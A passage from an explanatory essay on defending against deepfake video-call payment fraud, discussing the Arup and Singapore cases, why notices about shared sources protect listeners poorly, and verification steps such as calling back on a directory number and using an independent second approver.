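Lee and Lee suggest showing users whether agents share the same tools, memory or sources. An honest service could likewise notify listeners that one AI generates every speaker. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research in which people counted dependent sources as independent support even after being told not to. A notice therefore protects listeners less than preventing the false agreement would.

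In the call with the false Wong, several people's speech arrived through one account. Meeting software could warn participants when this happens, though it would need to allow for colleagues who share a conference room. The warning would not appear when fraudsters build their own imitation of the software, as BlueNoroff did.

### Calling back on a known number

The simplest check is to leave the meeting and phone the person who supposedly made the request, using a number from the company directory. The call provides evidence from a source that whoever runs the meeting does not control. As an invented example, suppose the real finance chief would confirm a genuine request 95% of the time, and a fraudster could intercept the call and confirm a false one 1% of the time. A confirmation would then multiply the odds that the request is genuine by 95, so an employee who left the meeting at 5 to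 1 would now be at 475 to 1. That one call is almost as strong as evidence from three independent colleagues, which would multiply the odds by 125.

Victims discovered the Arup fraud, the false meeting with Wong and the false chairman by contacting the real person or head office, but only after they had paid. The Arup employee made 15 transfers in about a week, and a call after the first would have prevented the other 14. Early discovery can also help recover money. The finance director in Singapore alerted his bank a day after his transfer, and police recovered nearly all the money.

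The Singapore police advise companies to verify transfer instructions through established channels, which rules out calling a number that came with the request. Replying to a message doesn't verify the sender either. In the attack that Inman and Hernandez investigated, the first contact came from a real executive's Telegram account, which the attackers had hijacked. The executive had posted a warning on another social media profile. Kaspersky therefore recommends verifying even trusted contacts through a different channel.

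Fraudsters work hard to stop employees from calling back to verify a request. They describe the transaction as secret, and in the 2025 Singapore case they had the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement. An employee who believes the story may think that checking would breach confidence. A company can remove that pressure by announcing in advance that no one can override the duty to call back before a payment above a set amount. Executives then have to accept that staff will sometimes phone them about genuine requests, and that a payment may wait while they are on a flight.

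Requiring a second person to approve payments helps only if that person has a separate source of information. The Arup fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting, so two real employees could have approved the transfers after watching the same recording. In the false chairman case, the finance chief was a second real person but relied on the chief executive's word. The second approver should be someone who was not on the call, and should make the call-back personally instead of asking the first employee how it went.
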